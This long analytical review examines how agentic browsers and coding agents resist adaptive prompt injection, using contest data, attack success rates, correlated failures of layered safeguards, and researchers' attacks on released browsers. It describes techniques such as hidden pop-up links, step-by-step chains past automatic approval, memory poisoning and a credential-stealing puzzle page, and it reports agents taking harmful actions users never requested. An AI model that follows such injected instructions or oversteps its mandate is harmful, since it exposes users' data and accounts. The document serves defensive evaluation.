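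Some of the defences guard against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of the model. The simplest add instructions to the prompt, as spotlighting does. Others train the model on known attacks, or use a separate detector to check its input or output. The rest rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs each task twice, replacing the user's request the second time with a harmless request for a summary. If the model calls for the same action both times, MELON raises an alarm, because something the model read must have prompted the action.

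| Kind of defence | Example | Rate against fixed attacks | Rate against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | – | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly wrote hostile text, scored how close it came to working and used the score to write the next version. Against the detectors, the program also received the detector's confidence score, which it could use to improve attempts that had narrowly failed. PIGuard resisted the attacks best of the four detectors, and the other three failed more than 90% of the time.

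Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 69 against MELON. On a subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. A defence counted as broken if any participant broke it, which is reasonable because only one person needs to find a working attack.

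These results are evidence against relying on any one such defence. Google uses spotlighting in Chrome, though it assumes that the technique will sometimes fail. The results are weaker evidence about a whole product, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation, and most of the 12 were research methods or stand-alone filters. None was a commercial stack in which an attack has to get past a trained model, a probe and an action classifier. They also report that their attacks kept working against several detectors combined, but their headline rates are for single defences.

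They also gave the attacker a large computing budget, and say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break. A rate of 95% therefore means the search nearly always ended in a working attack. A vendor can't tell from that rate whether the search took an afternoon or a month, which matters a great deal if low rates protect users mainly by making attacks take more time and money.

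### Pop-ups that change after each failure

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) comes closer to agentic browsing. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues placed pop-ups on mock versions of ten real websites, including Amazon and the BBC. Each pop-up looks like an ordinary notice, such as one saying the user's session has expired. Its button leads to a page or file the attacker controls, but the address appears only in the page's code, so a defence that examines a screenshot can't detect it.

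The researchers tested two kinds of agent. One receives only screenshots, and the other, which they call a browser-use agent, also receives a list of the elements it can click or type into. They counted a compromise if, before any alarm went off, the agent downloaded the attacker's file, typed something into the attacker's login form or granted the attacker's page a permission. In the adaptive version, a second model received a description of the defence and rewrote the pop-up after each failure, with at most ten evaluations per page. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times.

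The adaptive attacks compromised the browser-use agent in 91.99% of runs on average across 11 defences, and the screenshot agent in 91.87% across ten. These averages are weaker evidence about adaptation than they seem, because the original, fixed pop-ups had already compromised the undefended browser-use agent in 89.3% of runs and the undefended screenshot agent in 92.0%. For the browser-use agent, nine of the 11 defences lowered the 89.3% figure by at most 2.3 percentage points, and some raised it, so an attacker had little reason to adapt to those nine.

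Adapting the attack made a difference where a defence had worked. SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious visual patterns and phrases in screenshots, had held the browser-use agent's compromise rate to 15.9%. Once the attacker could revise the pop-up, the rate rose to 80.6%. SnapGuard's earlier success was partly accidental, because nearly all its alarms came from a check on visual complexity that was triggered by the plain borders in the test screenshots. The attacker could change the page's background as well as its wording.

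DeAction, which compares each proposed action with the user's task, is the study's closest equivalent to an action classifier. It kept more of its effect on the browser-use agent, where adaptation raised the compromise rate from 70.4% to 74.1%, than on the screenshot agent, where the rate rose from 60.9% to 88.3%. DeAction also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 browser-use runs on harmless pages, so few people would want to use it in this form. The researchers had replaced its original guard model with a small general-purpose one, which may have hurt DeAction's performance.

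Zhang and colleagues then retrained a detector called WARD on their own attack pages. Compromises fell to zero, but the detector now flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for the browser-use agent and 38.9% for the screenshot agent, compared with 1.1% before. The zero also seems to come from the test with fixed pop-ups, because they compare it with figures from that test. An attacker who adapted to the retrained detector might still succeed.

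The 92% can't be assumed to hold for Claude in Chrome or Google's agent. The main agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that anyone can download. The finished attacks also worked on two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, with average compromise rates between 83.9% and 94.7%. But the study tested no flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and none of those vendors' own probes or classifiers. Attacks succeeded about nine times in ten against the study's undefended agents, compared with 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 without safeguards in Anthropic's browser test. The two tests also used different attacks, and a pop-up like the study's could fool a person too.

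The SnapGuard result does carry over as a warning about how rates are measured. A vendor could have accurately reported a rate of 15.9% against fixed pages, but the rate for an attacker with ten tries would have been five times as high.

### 272,000 attempts by people

The best evidence on how well leading models resist attackers who adapt comes from a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI companies. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call software tools, write code or operate a computer through screenshots. None used a commercial agentic browser, although some of the computer-use scenarios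 put the attack in a web page's sidebar or advertisements.

The organisers gave the attackers unusually good conditions. Each could read the conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, and saw how the agent responded before trying again. The attackers also had to meet an unusual requirement, since an attack in nearly every scenario counted only if the agent's final message did not reveal to the user what had happened.

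Every model failed some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates would have been higher without the requirement to hide the attack, since the most resistant models carried out the harmful action itself in 1% to 3% of cases. Opus 4.5 looks much worse when the results are counted by scenario. Attackers broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios analysed, and they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37.

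This difference in counting also explains much of the gap between the 0.5% here and the 90% or more in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Nasr and colleagues mostly measured whether a search eventually succeeded, while Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by total attempts. Even a search that always succeeds eventually can have a very low rate on the second measure.

Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. This gives defenders of release some support, because Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts from people who were learning as they went, and they didn't find a trick that made its rate climb. Critics can reply that the attacks also kept succeeding. Together, these points suggest that for a strong model a low rate can survive adaptation by people, in the limited sense that each further success takes about as many attempts as the last.

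Some of the more vulnerable models did less well, and their failures came faster once someone had discovered a broadly useful attack. One participant's family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The average participant's results are therefore a poor measure of the danger from the best participant.

The contest didn't test complete products, because the organisers asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally ran with their models. Most of the models also ran without thinking enabled. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to a single-turn attack, since real attackers see much less than the contestants did. That is reasonable as far as information is concerned, but real attackers could also work over several turns, which the rules excluded, and wouldn't always need to hide the result.

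### Why fifteen tries achieve less than the formula predicts

The Opus 5 results that Schneier quoted come from a Gray Swan benchmark built on a later set of 28 scenarios in the same contest format. It again covers coding, tool use and computer use. The testers selected 1,130 of the contestants' attacks, choosing ones that transferred well between models. Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards but ran other companies' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards.

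The formula for independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, overestimates the attacker's chances after 15 tries for all three models with a published single-try rate:

| Model | One try, measured | Fifteen tries, by the formula | Fifteen tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The likely reason is that successes cluster in a few weak scenarios, as they did in Anthropic's browser test, and repeated successes in the same scenario count as only one broken scenario. Suppose all of Opus 5's successes came from just one of the 28. Tries in that scenario would have to succeed 5.6% of the time to average 0.2% across all 28. Fifteen tries would then have about a 58% chance of breaking it, and dividing by 28 gives 2.1% overall, almost exactly the measured rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, six weak scenarios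 with a success rate of about 14% per try would give roughly 19%. The true pattern is surely messier, but a few weak scenarios are enough to explain the gap.

The Opus 5 figures also rest on very few successful attacks. If Anthropic ran each attack once, a 0.2% success rate across 1,130 attacks means two or three successes, compared with five or six for Opus 4.8. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is much too large to be due to chance, though some of it may reflect which models the original attackers targeted.

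More importantly, the fifteen tries on this benchmark come from a fixed set of attacks, so nobody improved an attack after watching Opus 5 resist the previous one. The benchmark therefore measures persistence without adaptation, and Anthropic warns in the same system card that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

Anthropic's computer-use test gets closer to adaptation. There, an automated attacker from Gray Swan called Shade optimised its attacks directly against the test scenarios, with 200 tries at each of 14. The results also show the clustering directly:

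| Model, with thinking | Tries that succeeded, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Tries that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |

Without probes, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.54% of the time, or about 15 times in 2,800 tries. All 15 successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about one try in 13 succeeded. If the successes had been spread evenly across the scenarios, the formula would predict that 200 tries at each would break about nine of them.

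Probes made each try less likely to succeed, but the attacker still broke about as many scenarios with them as without them. They helped Opus 5 more in Anthropic's coding test, where Shade reused attacks it had optimised against earlier models. There, probes cut the number of broken scenarios from 13 of 40 to 4. This may be because an attacker that can adapt to the scenario has enough tries to get around a probe, while one reusing earlier attacks doesn't, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure. Neither test included the action classifier that runs in the browser under automatic approval.

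Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did far worse on the same kind of test earlier in the year. According to figures collected by the website SuperAlign, an attacker given 200 tries succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages equal 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so Anthropic may well have used the same 14 scenarios as it did for Opus 5. If so, the number of scenarios that a persistent attacker could break with safeguards on fell from eight to one between February and July 2026. That would be substantial progress against an adaptive attacker, at least an automated one.

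### Practising on one's own copy

Anthropic responds to results like these by saying that its tests are "deliberately permissive", since real attackers rarely know their target's set-up and risk detection with each failure. But anyone can subscribe to Claude in Chrome and rehearse attacks on their own account. Cost estimates published by Zverev and colleagues put one browser task without their safeguard at well under a dollar, so the 500 tries that a 0.2% success rate implies might cost a few hundred dollars.

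An attack that took hundreds of tries to find can be fairly dependable once found. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again. The residual rate is therefore a much better measure of how much effort it takes to find a working attack than of the danger to the next person who opens the page.

But the re-runs used the same scenario, down to the wording of the conversation. A stranger's agent will be doing a different task, with different mail in the inbox and perhaps different approval settings. Some attacks still work after such changes, like the family that worked in 21 scenarios, though the attacker could adjust a few words for each. Others depend on details an outsider wouldn't know, such as the identifier of a particular email. No published test has measured how much an attack's success rate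 drops when it is used on an unfamiliar account instead of the attacker's own.

Practising on easier targets doesn't seem to help attackers beat the strongest models. None of the contest attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, however, worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. Someone who wants to attack Claude users therefore probably has to practise on Claude, where Anthropic can watch, or on a model about as resistant.

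Anthropic has a chance to catch an attacker who rehearses early on, because its probes would detect hundreds of hostile texts arriving in one account. It also already collects attacks from real use to train later models. But an attacker can spread the rehearsal across several accounts, and from outside it looks much like a security researcher's testing or a user running into a series of bad pages. Anthropic also has to detect the rehearsal quickly, because the attacker needs only one working attack.

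Because successful attacks cluster in certain scenarios, someone trying to hijack one particular person's agent during one particular task might fail even after thousands of tries if that task is hard to attack. A criminal who only wants money can look for a weak scenario first, then plant the attack where agents are likely to be doing that task. For this attacker, the success rate in the weakest common task matters more than the average over all tasks, but vendors publish the average.

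On balance, Anthropic's reply is convincing when attackers are casual or are targeting an individual whose set-up they don't know. It is much less convincing when an attacker is patient and will accept any victim. Irarrázaval's assistant fits this reading, since 6,000 emails failed to get a secret out of it. It ran on Opus 4.6, the same model that attackers beat in most of the computer-use scenarios, but contestants had to beat one particular assistant.

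### A rehearsal, then a stranger's account

Live bug bounties, in which outsiders attack a current model for prize money, come closest to showing whether low rates hold against attackers who adapt. Anthropic included bounty results in earlier system cards, but in July 2026 it was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 and promised to add the results later. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also lists a public Gray Swan bounty for prompt injection among the outside tests of its open model. The AI centre at NIST, the American standards agency, took part in the 2026 contest, and NIST calls such competitions "a unique way to assess" security under adversarial pressure.

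A bounty that lets people attack the target directly still can't show whether practicing on their own copy helps. Testing that would take two stages. In the first, skilled attackers would get ordinary subscriptions to a released agentic browser, with its default safeguards on, and several weeks to develop attacks however they liked. In the second, the testers would set up accounts the attackers had never seen, each with its own mail, logins and everyday tasks. Each attacker could then plant a few attacks in emails or on pages that the agents using those accounts would read, but wouldn't see the results.

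The testers would report how many planted attacks succeeded and in which tasks, and the vendor would report which attackers it spotted during the rehearsal and how soon. If attacks that worked in rehearsal mostly failed on the unfamiliar accounts, or the vendor blocked the attackers before the second stage, a low published rate would be roughly as reassuring as vendors want it to be. If even a few attackers had an attack that worked on most of the accounts, the rate would have reflected only how long they needed to prepare.

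## Whether the layers fail separately or together

An attacker who has learned to fool the model still has to get past the other layers. Each layer makes an attack much harder if it catches what the others miss, but adds little otherwise. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic says that its probes act on incoming data and its action classifier on outgoing actions, "so that the two layers fail independently". The Decoder repeated this claim without qualification.

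### Two meanings of "independently"

Anthropic bases the claim on the layers acting at different points. That separation is real and useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the layers fail independently in the statistical sense, where a miss by one doesn't change the probability of a miss by the other. A bank might check a caller's date of birth when the call begins and their mother's maiden name before a transfer, but a thief who has stolen the customer's file will pass both checks.

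Anthropic was more careful when it explained the same design for its coding agent. It conceded that an injection that hijacks the agent might also get past the action classifier. It claimed only that beating both layers is "significantly harder than either alone", which can be true even if the layers miss many of the same attacks.

### How much overlap costs

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both (10% of 10%). If both layers miss the same attacks, 10% get past both and the second layer adds no protection. In between, the share of attacks that get past both is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each layer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.3, that share is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%.

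So with a modest correlation, nearly four times as many attacks get through as would if the layers failed independently. This multiple grows as the layers improve. If each layer misses only 1% of attacks, one attack in 10,000 gets through when failures are independent, compared with about one in 325 when the correlation is 0.3.

Misses can be correlated even when neither layer affects the other, because some attacks are harder to stop. Suppose four-fifths of attacks are crude and each layer misses 2.5% of them, while the other fifth are skilled and each layer misses 40% of them. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, 3.25% of all attacks get past both layers. An attacker who uses only skilled attacks gets past both layers 16% of the time.

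Layers can also stop more attacks together than they would if they failed independently. If each one catches what the other misses, nothing gets through. Anthropic aims for something like this in its design, since a message that looks harmless as text may still lead to an obviously wrong action, such as forwarding confidential mail to a stranger.

### What share each addition let through

Anthropic's published attack success rates give a rough estimate of what each safeguard contributed. The rate with a safeguard divided by the rate without it is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the safeguard let through.

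| Safeguard added | Model | Test | Rate without | Rate with | Share let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 probes | Opus 4.5 | Browser, older attacks | 8.0% | 1.4% | about 18% |
| November 2025 probes | Opus 4.5 | Browser, newer attacks | 17.6% | 16.7% | 95% |
| 2026 probes | Opus 4.8, thinking | Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 30% |
| 2026 probes | Opus 4.8, thinking | Computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 72% |
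| 2026 probes and action classifier | Opus 4.8, thinking | Browser | 31.5% | 0.08% | 0.3% |

The first two rows show that the probes' value depends on the attacks. It may also depend on the model, because a probe only adds a warning, which the model has to act on. In the coding test, 29% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Sonnet 5 still got through with the probes in place, compared with 91% for Mythos 5. Each percentage is based on only a few dozen successful attacks, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

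The browser result is far better than any result for probes alone. Without safeguards, about 406 of 1,290 tries succeeded against Opus 4.8, and with both layers on, one did. The action classifier very likely accounts for much of this drop, since nothing else in the table suggests that probes alone could stop 99.7% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. But the table can't confirm this, because Anthropic improved its browser safeguards between May and June 2026, and the probes may have become much better at stopping these particular attacks.

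### Measurements of one layer at a time

Determining whether the layers fail independently requires knowing how each performs alone on the same attacks. Anthropic's published browser results include one for the November 2025 probes on Opus 4.5, but none for the current probes alone or the action classifier alone.

More is known about the classifier in Claude Code. In Anthropic's first tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what an employee had asked for, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. According to Anthropic, the classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points, so they should be harder to catch than ordinary ones.

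These figures allow a rough check of the independence claim. In the other two tests, the probes let through 30% to 72% of successful browser attacks. If they did the same here, and the classifier independently missed 5.7% of those, then between 1.7% and 4.1% would have got past both. That would be 7 to 17 successes against Opus 4.8, but Anthropic found only one. On this evidence, the layers did better than they would have if they failed independently, which counts in Anthropic's favour.

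The comparison mixes different tests, though, and a possible, less flattering explanation is that the browser attacks called for the kind of blatant theft that an action check catches most easily. The red-teamers wrote those attacks against an older model, and Anthropic doesn't say whether they ever faced the classifier. If they were trying only to fool the model, they had no reason to choose an action that looked like part of the user's task. An attacker who knows about both layers would look for something that passes both, and the average overlap across other people's attacks doesn't measure how likely that attacker is to succeed.

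OpenAI's action check did much worse in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. When GPT-5.6 Sol had full access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 19.03% of attacks succeeded. With Auto-review, a mode in which an automated check takes over approvals, 5.83% succeeded, so about 31% of the otherwise successful attacks got through. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the time Anthropic published the result, but the test is still a reason not to assume that every check on outgoing actions will stop nearly all attacks.

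Anthropic could find out fairly easily whether the layers fail separately or together. It could run each attack with both layers recording their decisions but not intervening, then publish how many attacks the probe alone would have caught, how many the classifier alone would have caught, and how many both would have missed. The results would be most informative if the attackers had practised against the whole stack.

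### Causes that could defeat several layers at once

Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when one weakness or event defeats several safeguards together. Anthropic's stack has a few plausible candidates.

One reason the layers may fail together is that they share training material. Anthropic uses its library of successful attacks to improve both its models and its deployed safeguards, so a technique missing from the library will be new to both the model and the probes. The results for Opus 4.5 are consistent with this. Both layers did worse on the newer attacks than on the older ones. The model without safeguards failed more than twice as often, and the probes stopped almost nothing. Changes to the test may explain some of the model's decline, but they are a poor explanation for the probes' collapse.

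The action classifier has partly separate origins. Anthropic tuned the Claude Code version to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, using examples from its own staff's sessions, and expects it to block a dangerous action whatever the cause. Because the classifier never receives the text of an injection, a new phrasing should make no difference to it.

The layers may also fail together because they are themselves language models. In Anthropic's first account, the Claude Code classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, which is from the same family as the models it supervised. Models from different companies share weaknesses too. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked at least 44% of the time on every other model in their contest. Nasr and colleagues reported that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. Neither result involves a classifier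 shielded from the hostile text, so they are stronger evidence against stacking two scanners than against pairing a scanner with an action check.

But even a shielded classifier reads the same request as the agent, so a vague request can lead the agent to overstep and the classifier to allow it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. When a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", for example, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history.

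besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test of this problem. It used 128 scenarios built on routine maintenance, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Claude took 142 actions that automatic approval should have blocked, and 115 of them, or 81%, went ahead. Nobody was attacking the agent, and another Claude model did the first round of labelling, with people checking its work. The scenarios were also meant to be difficult, so 81% is no estimate of everyday misses. But the test does suggest that the classifier is weakest where the user's request gives it least to go on, which is also where an attacker has most room to pass off an action as part of the job.

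The classifier misses nearly all attacks of some kinds, such as the email with a false supplier address, however clear the request is, even if it misses only 1% of attacks on average. Only the probe and the model's own caution can then stop these attacks.

The danger may also be spread over several steps. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Johann Rehberger got past automatic approval in three or four runs out of five with a chain in which each step was reasonable on its own. The samples were tiny and the target was a coding agent rather than a browser, but the weakness would apply to any check that judges actions mainly one at a time.

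Safeguards can also fail together when an action bypasses them. Claude Code doesn't send every action to its classifier. For instance, the agent can edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can review and undo those edits. According to besthub.dev, 93 of the 253 actions in the outside test bypassed the classifier in this way, including 51 of the 115 that should have been blocked. Anthropic says that in the browser the classifier checks every action Claude takes on its own, which would close that particular gap.

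An ordinary software bug in the browser extension could defeat three layers at once. Suppose the bug let a page submit text as though the user had typed it. The probe scans what the agent reads from pages, so it might never examine this text. The model would treat the text as a legitimate order, and the classifier would find that the resulting action matched the forged request. None of the published attack success rates measure this risk, because they come from tests that put hostile text where the safeguards are designed to look for it.

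The browser version of the classifier is less separated from hostile text than the coding version, because it can receive the latest screenshot. Anthropic has a reason to include this extra information, since much of the improvement after Apollo's attacks came from telling the classifier more about the environment it was protecting. But when Anthropic gave the coding version everything the agent had read and written, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. No published test shows whether text in a screenshot can mislead the browser classifier, and until one does, the argument from separation is weaker for the browser than for the coding agent.

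### Three layers measured in sequence

In *The Cognitive Firewall*, Lan and Kaul (2026), who work at eBay, measured each layer of a three-layer prototype defense for browser agents. First, a scan in the browser looks for hidden text. A language model, Llama 3 8B, then checks the remaining text for manipulation and plans the agent's actions. Finally, a fixed rule blocks any request to a site outside an approved list, and blocks requests that change something if the user's task only involves reading.

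They ran the prototype on 1,000 samples, about a third of which were harmless tasks. The attack success rate fell with each layer they added:

| Layers switched on | Attacks that got through | Share of the remaining attacks that the newest layer let through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – |
| Hidden-text scan | 86.9% | 87% |
| Scan and language model | 39.2% | 45% |
| Scan, language model and fixed rule | 0.88% | 2% |

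The fixed rule contributed most, stopping 259 of the 265 attacks that got past the first two layers. In the other six, each action satisfied the rule, but together the actions did something the task didn't call for. Crosley describes the same weakness in a quite different product.

Lan and Kaul also tested 300 attacks in which the attacker knew the design. The overall success rate was 0.67%, slightly lower than before, but this averages three strategies, and an attacker would choose the best one. Two of the strategies never succeeded. The third wrapped the harmful instruction in polite, businesslike language. The language model stopped only 39% of those attacks, compared with more than 90% for the other two strategies, and 2% got past all three layers. Because that is two successes in 100 tries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

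Those two successes are a clear case of common-cause failure. In this prototype, the fixed rule depends on an upstream judgement of whether a task involves only reading or also making changes. Persuasive wording got the attack past the language model and also caused the task to be classified as one that allows changes, which relaxed the rule. The rule was deterministic, but the attacker could influence its input. SOPGuard has a similar weak point, because it can rely on a model to identify where text came from. In the Cognitive Firewall, a designer could probably remove this shared weakness by deciding the type of task from the user's words alone, before the agent opens any page.

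The study is better evidence about how layers can be connected than about how often real products fail. Lan and Kaul generated the attacks themselves, in categories that correspond to the three layers, so the layers would be expected to complement one another. The starting figure of 100% assumes that every attack succeeds against an unprotected agent, which is far from true of current models. Each layer also received only the attacks that earlier layers had missed, so the results can't show how much the layers' misses would have overlapped on the full set. The combined layers blocked 1.7% of harmless tasks, a rate the researchers think a company would accept more readily than someone browsing the open web.

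### When a classifier replaces the user's approval

Under manual approval, the person at the keyboard is the last layer. Automatic approval gives most of that job to the action classifier. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers is the best evidence on this change, and it also allows a direct measurement of correlated misses, because the testers and the classifier judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic published four of the counts, from which the rest follow by subtraction:

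| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The tester and the classifier missed 110 of the same commands, compared with about 100 if their misses had been independent. That is a correlation of only about 0.09, but testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier blocked and only 5% of those it allowed. The gap is probably not chance, unless the study used only a handful of different commands. So these testers were least useful on the commands the classifier allowed, where a second check was most needed. Adding a tester to the classifier would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110.

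Replacing the tester with the classifier, on the other hand, would have reduced the number of missed dangerous commands from 910 to 116. Willison points out that the classifier would still miss 11% of them, but manual approval missed 86%, so the classifier's miss rate is not a reason to prefer manual approval.

Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among Claude Code sessions that its safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Users chose the approval setting themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions. Neither comparison involved a browser or a prompt injection.

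Users also tend to turn off manual approval over time. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. A system that relies on user approval may therefore have one fewer layer of protection than its designers think. Automatic approval ignores the broadest standing permissions users have granted and sends the commands they cover to the classifier.

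Replacing the user's approval with a classifier has two drawbacks, however. A user knows facts that no classifier has, such as the supplier's real address, and a careful user may notice that something is wrong. Users also make different mistakes, so one may refuse a fraudulent transfer that another approves. Customers with automatic approval all depend on much the same classifier, so an action that gets past it in one account is likely to get past it in many others until Anthropic changes it. The switch almost certainly lowers the average number of misses, but it makes the remaining ones more alike across customers, which helps an attacker who plants a single page for many agents to read.

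Vendors can use a classifier for some actions and human confirmation for others. Anthropic still asks for confirmation before Claude downloads a file or enters sensitive information, and it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live computer systems. If a classifier handles the routine actions, people may read the few remaining prompts more carefully. Anthropic's testers caught more dangerous commands early in a session, before they had seen many prompts, but even then they approved about five out of six.

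## What outside researchers found in released products

Outside researchers have attacked the released versions of several agentic browsers, with whatever safeguards the vendor had switched on. They can look for weaknesses that no vendor's benchmark covers, such as a flaw in the software around the model. But most report only that an attack worked, not how often, so their findings can't confirm or refute a claim that 1% of attacks succeed.

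Researchers reported the first flaws soon after the first launches. Iqbal cites an August 2025 report by Brave, which makes a competing browser, of a prompt injection in Comet, which Perplexity had launched a month earlier. Staufer and colleagues record two kinds of flaw that researchers found in Comet that year. Text on a malicious page could make the agent carry out commands, and a specially built web address could extract data from services the user had connected. LayerX, a browser security company, showed that a single click could hijack Comet and steal data, according to The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*. On 30 October 2025, nine days after OpenAI launched Atlas, LayerX also reported an attack on that browser.

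### Seven browsers and the barriers between websites

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined the latest stable versions of seven products: Atlas, Comet, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Brave's Leo and Firefox's AI mode. They built test websites and asked each agent to summarise pages, read other tabs, fill in text boxes and recall earlier conversations. They wanted to learn what a hijacked agent could reach, so they didn't try to write sophisticated injections. They presented the results at a workshop in April, and the press reported them in July.

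Web pages often contain frames from other websites, such as advertisements. The same-origin policy stops a frame and the page around it from reading each other. Four of the agents read both: Claude, Comet, Chrome with Gemini, and Atlas in its agent mode. All four could also type into pages, so a successful prompt injection could make them copy data from one site to the other. The researchers write that, for these products, the policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

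The researchers demonstrated the theft on Atlas in both directions. In one version, the outer page stole the contents of a frame, which would work only on the few sites that let others embed their private pages. In the other, the frame stole the contents of the page around it, as a malicious advertisement might copy the email displayed beside it. The attacker needed a user to open the page and ask the agent about it.

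OpenAI declined the report because it thought the researchers lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. The two sides may disagree about how much the user's request helped the attack. In a separate baseline test, the researchers told each agent to do what the page said, and Atlas complied. Gemini, Claude and Comet refused, and the researchers didn't find a working injection for any of the three. For those products, they found that the browser's own barriers won't contain a successful injection, but they didn't measure how often one would succeed.

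Claude had the most powerful tools of the seven. It could run its own code in any page or frame, which the researchers confirmed by asking it to change a background colour. Like Atlas in agent mode, it could also read a password that the page displayed as dots. Roesner and Kohlbrenner singled it out in their advice to users for this reason. Anthropic blocked banking sites at the time, which limited what its tools could reach.

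The Chrome result is hard to reconcile with the design Google published in December 2025, which withholds frames from the agent if they come from sites unrelated to its task. Google's system may have judged the test frame relevant, or the limits may not have applied to a simple summary. The researchers also ran their tests just after Google released auto browse.

Memory poisoning, another risk in the study, can work without the agent following anyone's instructions. Atlas, Gemini and Comet all drew on saved conversations about other websites. Near the end of the experiments, Comet could list every animal that a fictional user had said she liked on a series of test pages. The researchers describe, but didn't carry out, an attack that uses a fake bank site with a false phone number. Even if the agent recognises the site as fraudulent during the visit, weeks later it may take the number from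 memory and give it to a user who asks how to call the bank. If such an attack works, it would be a problem for layered safeguards, because a probe would have nothing hostile to find when the user asks.

The agents with fewer permissions were generally safer. Leo, Copilot and Firefox's AI mode didn't read frames or type into pages. Firefox gave its agent only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. According to the University of Washington, Firefox's AI mode was both the least risky product and the most limited. Copilot freely read other open tabs but couldn't act on what it read.

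This supports the case for hard limits, although the products that did best also did the least for the user. The ranking is also out of date, because Copilot in Edge did well mainly for lack of a mode for taking actions, and it had one by September 2026. Microsoft helped fund the study through gifts, though its browser wasn't the only one to do well.

### One puzzle, six products

In June 2026 LayerX published an attack that had worked on all six products it tried: Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and three smaller browsers, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. Its researchers built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, so that the agent would start to act as if the usual rules didn't apply. The last step sent the agent to the user's own account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. There it copied login credentials, which were harmless test data, and gave them to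 the attacker's page.

The attack required the user to be signed in to GitHub already, open the malicious page and ask the agent to solve the puzzle. None of the six agents flagged the theft as a violation of its rules, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). LayerX doesn't give the product versions or say how many attempts it made, so we can't tell how reliably the attack worked.

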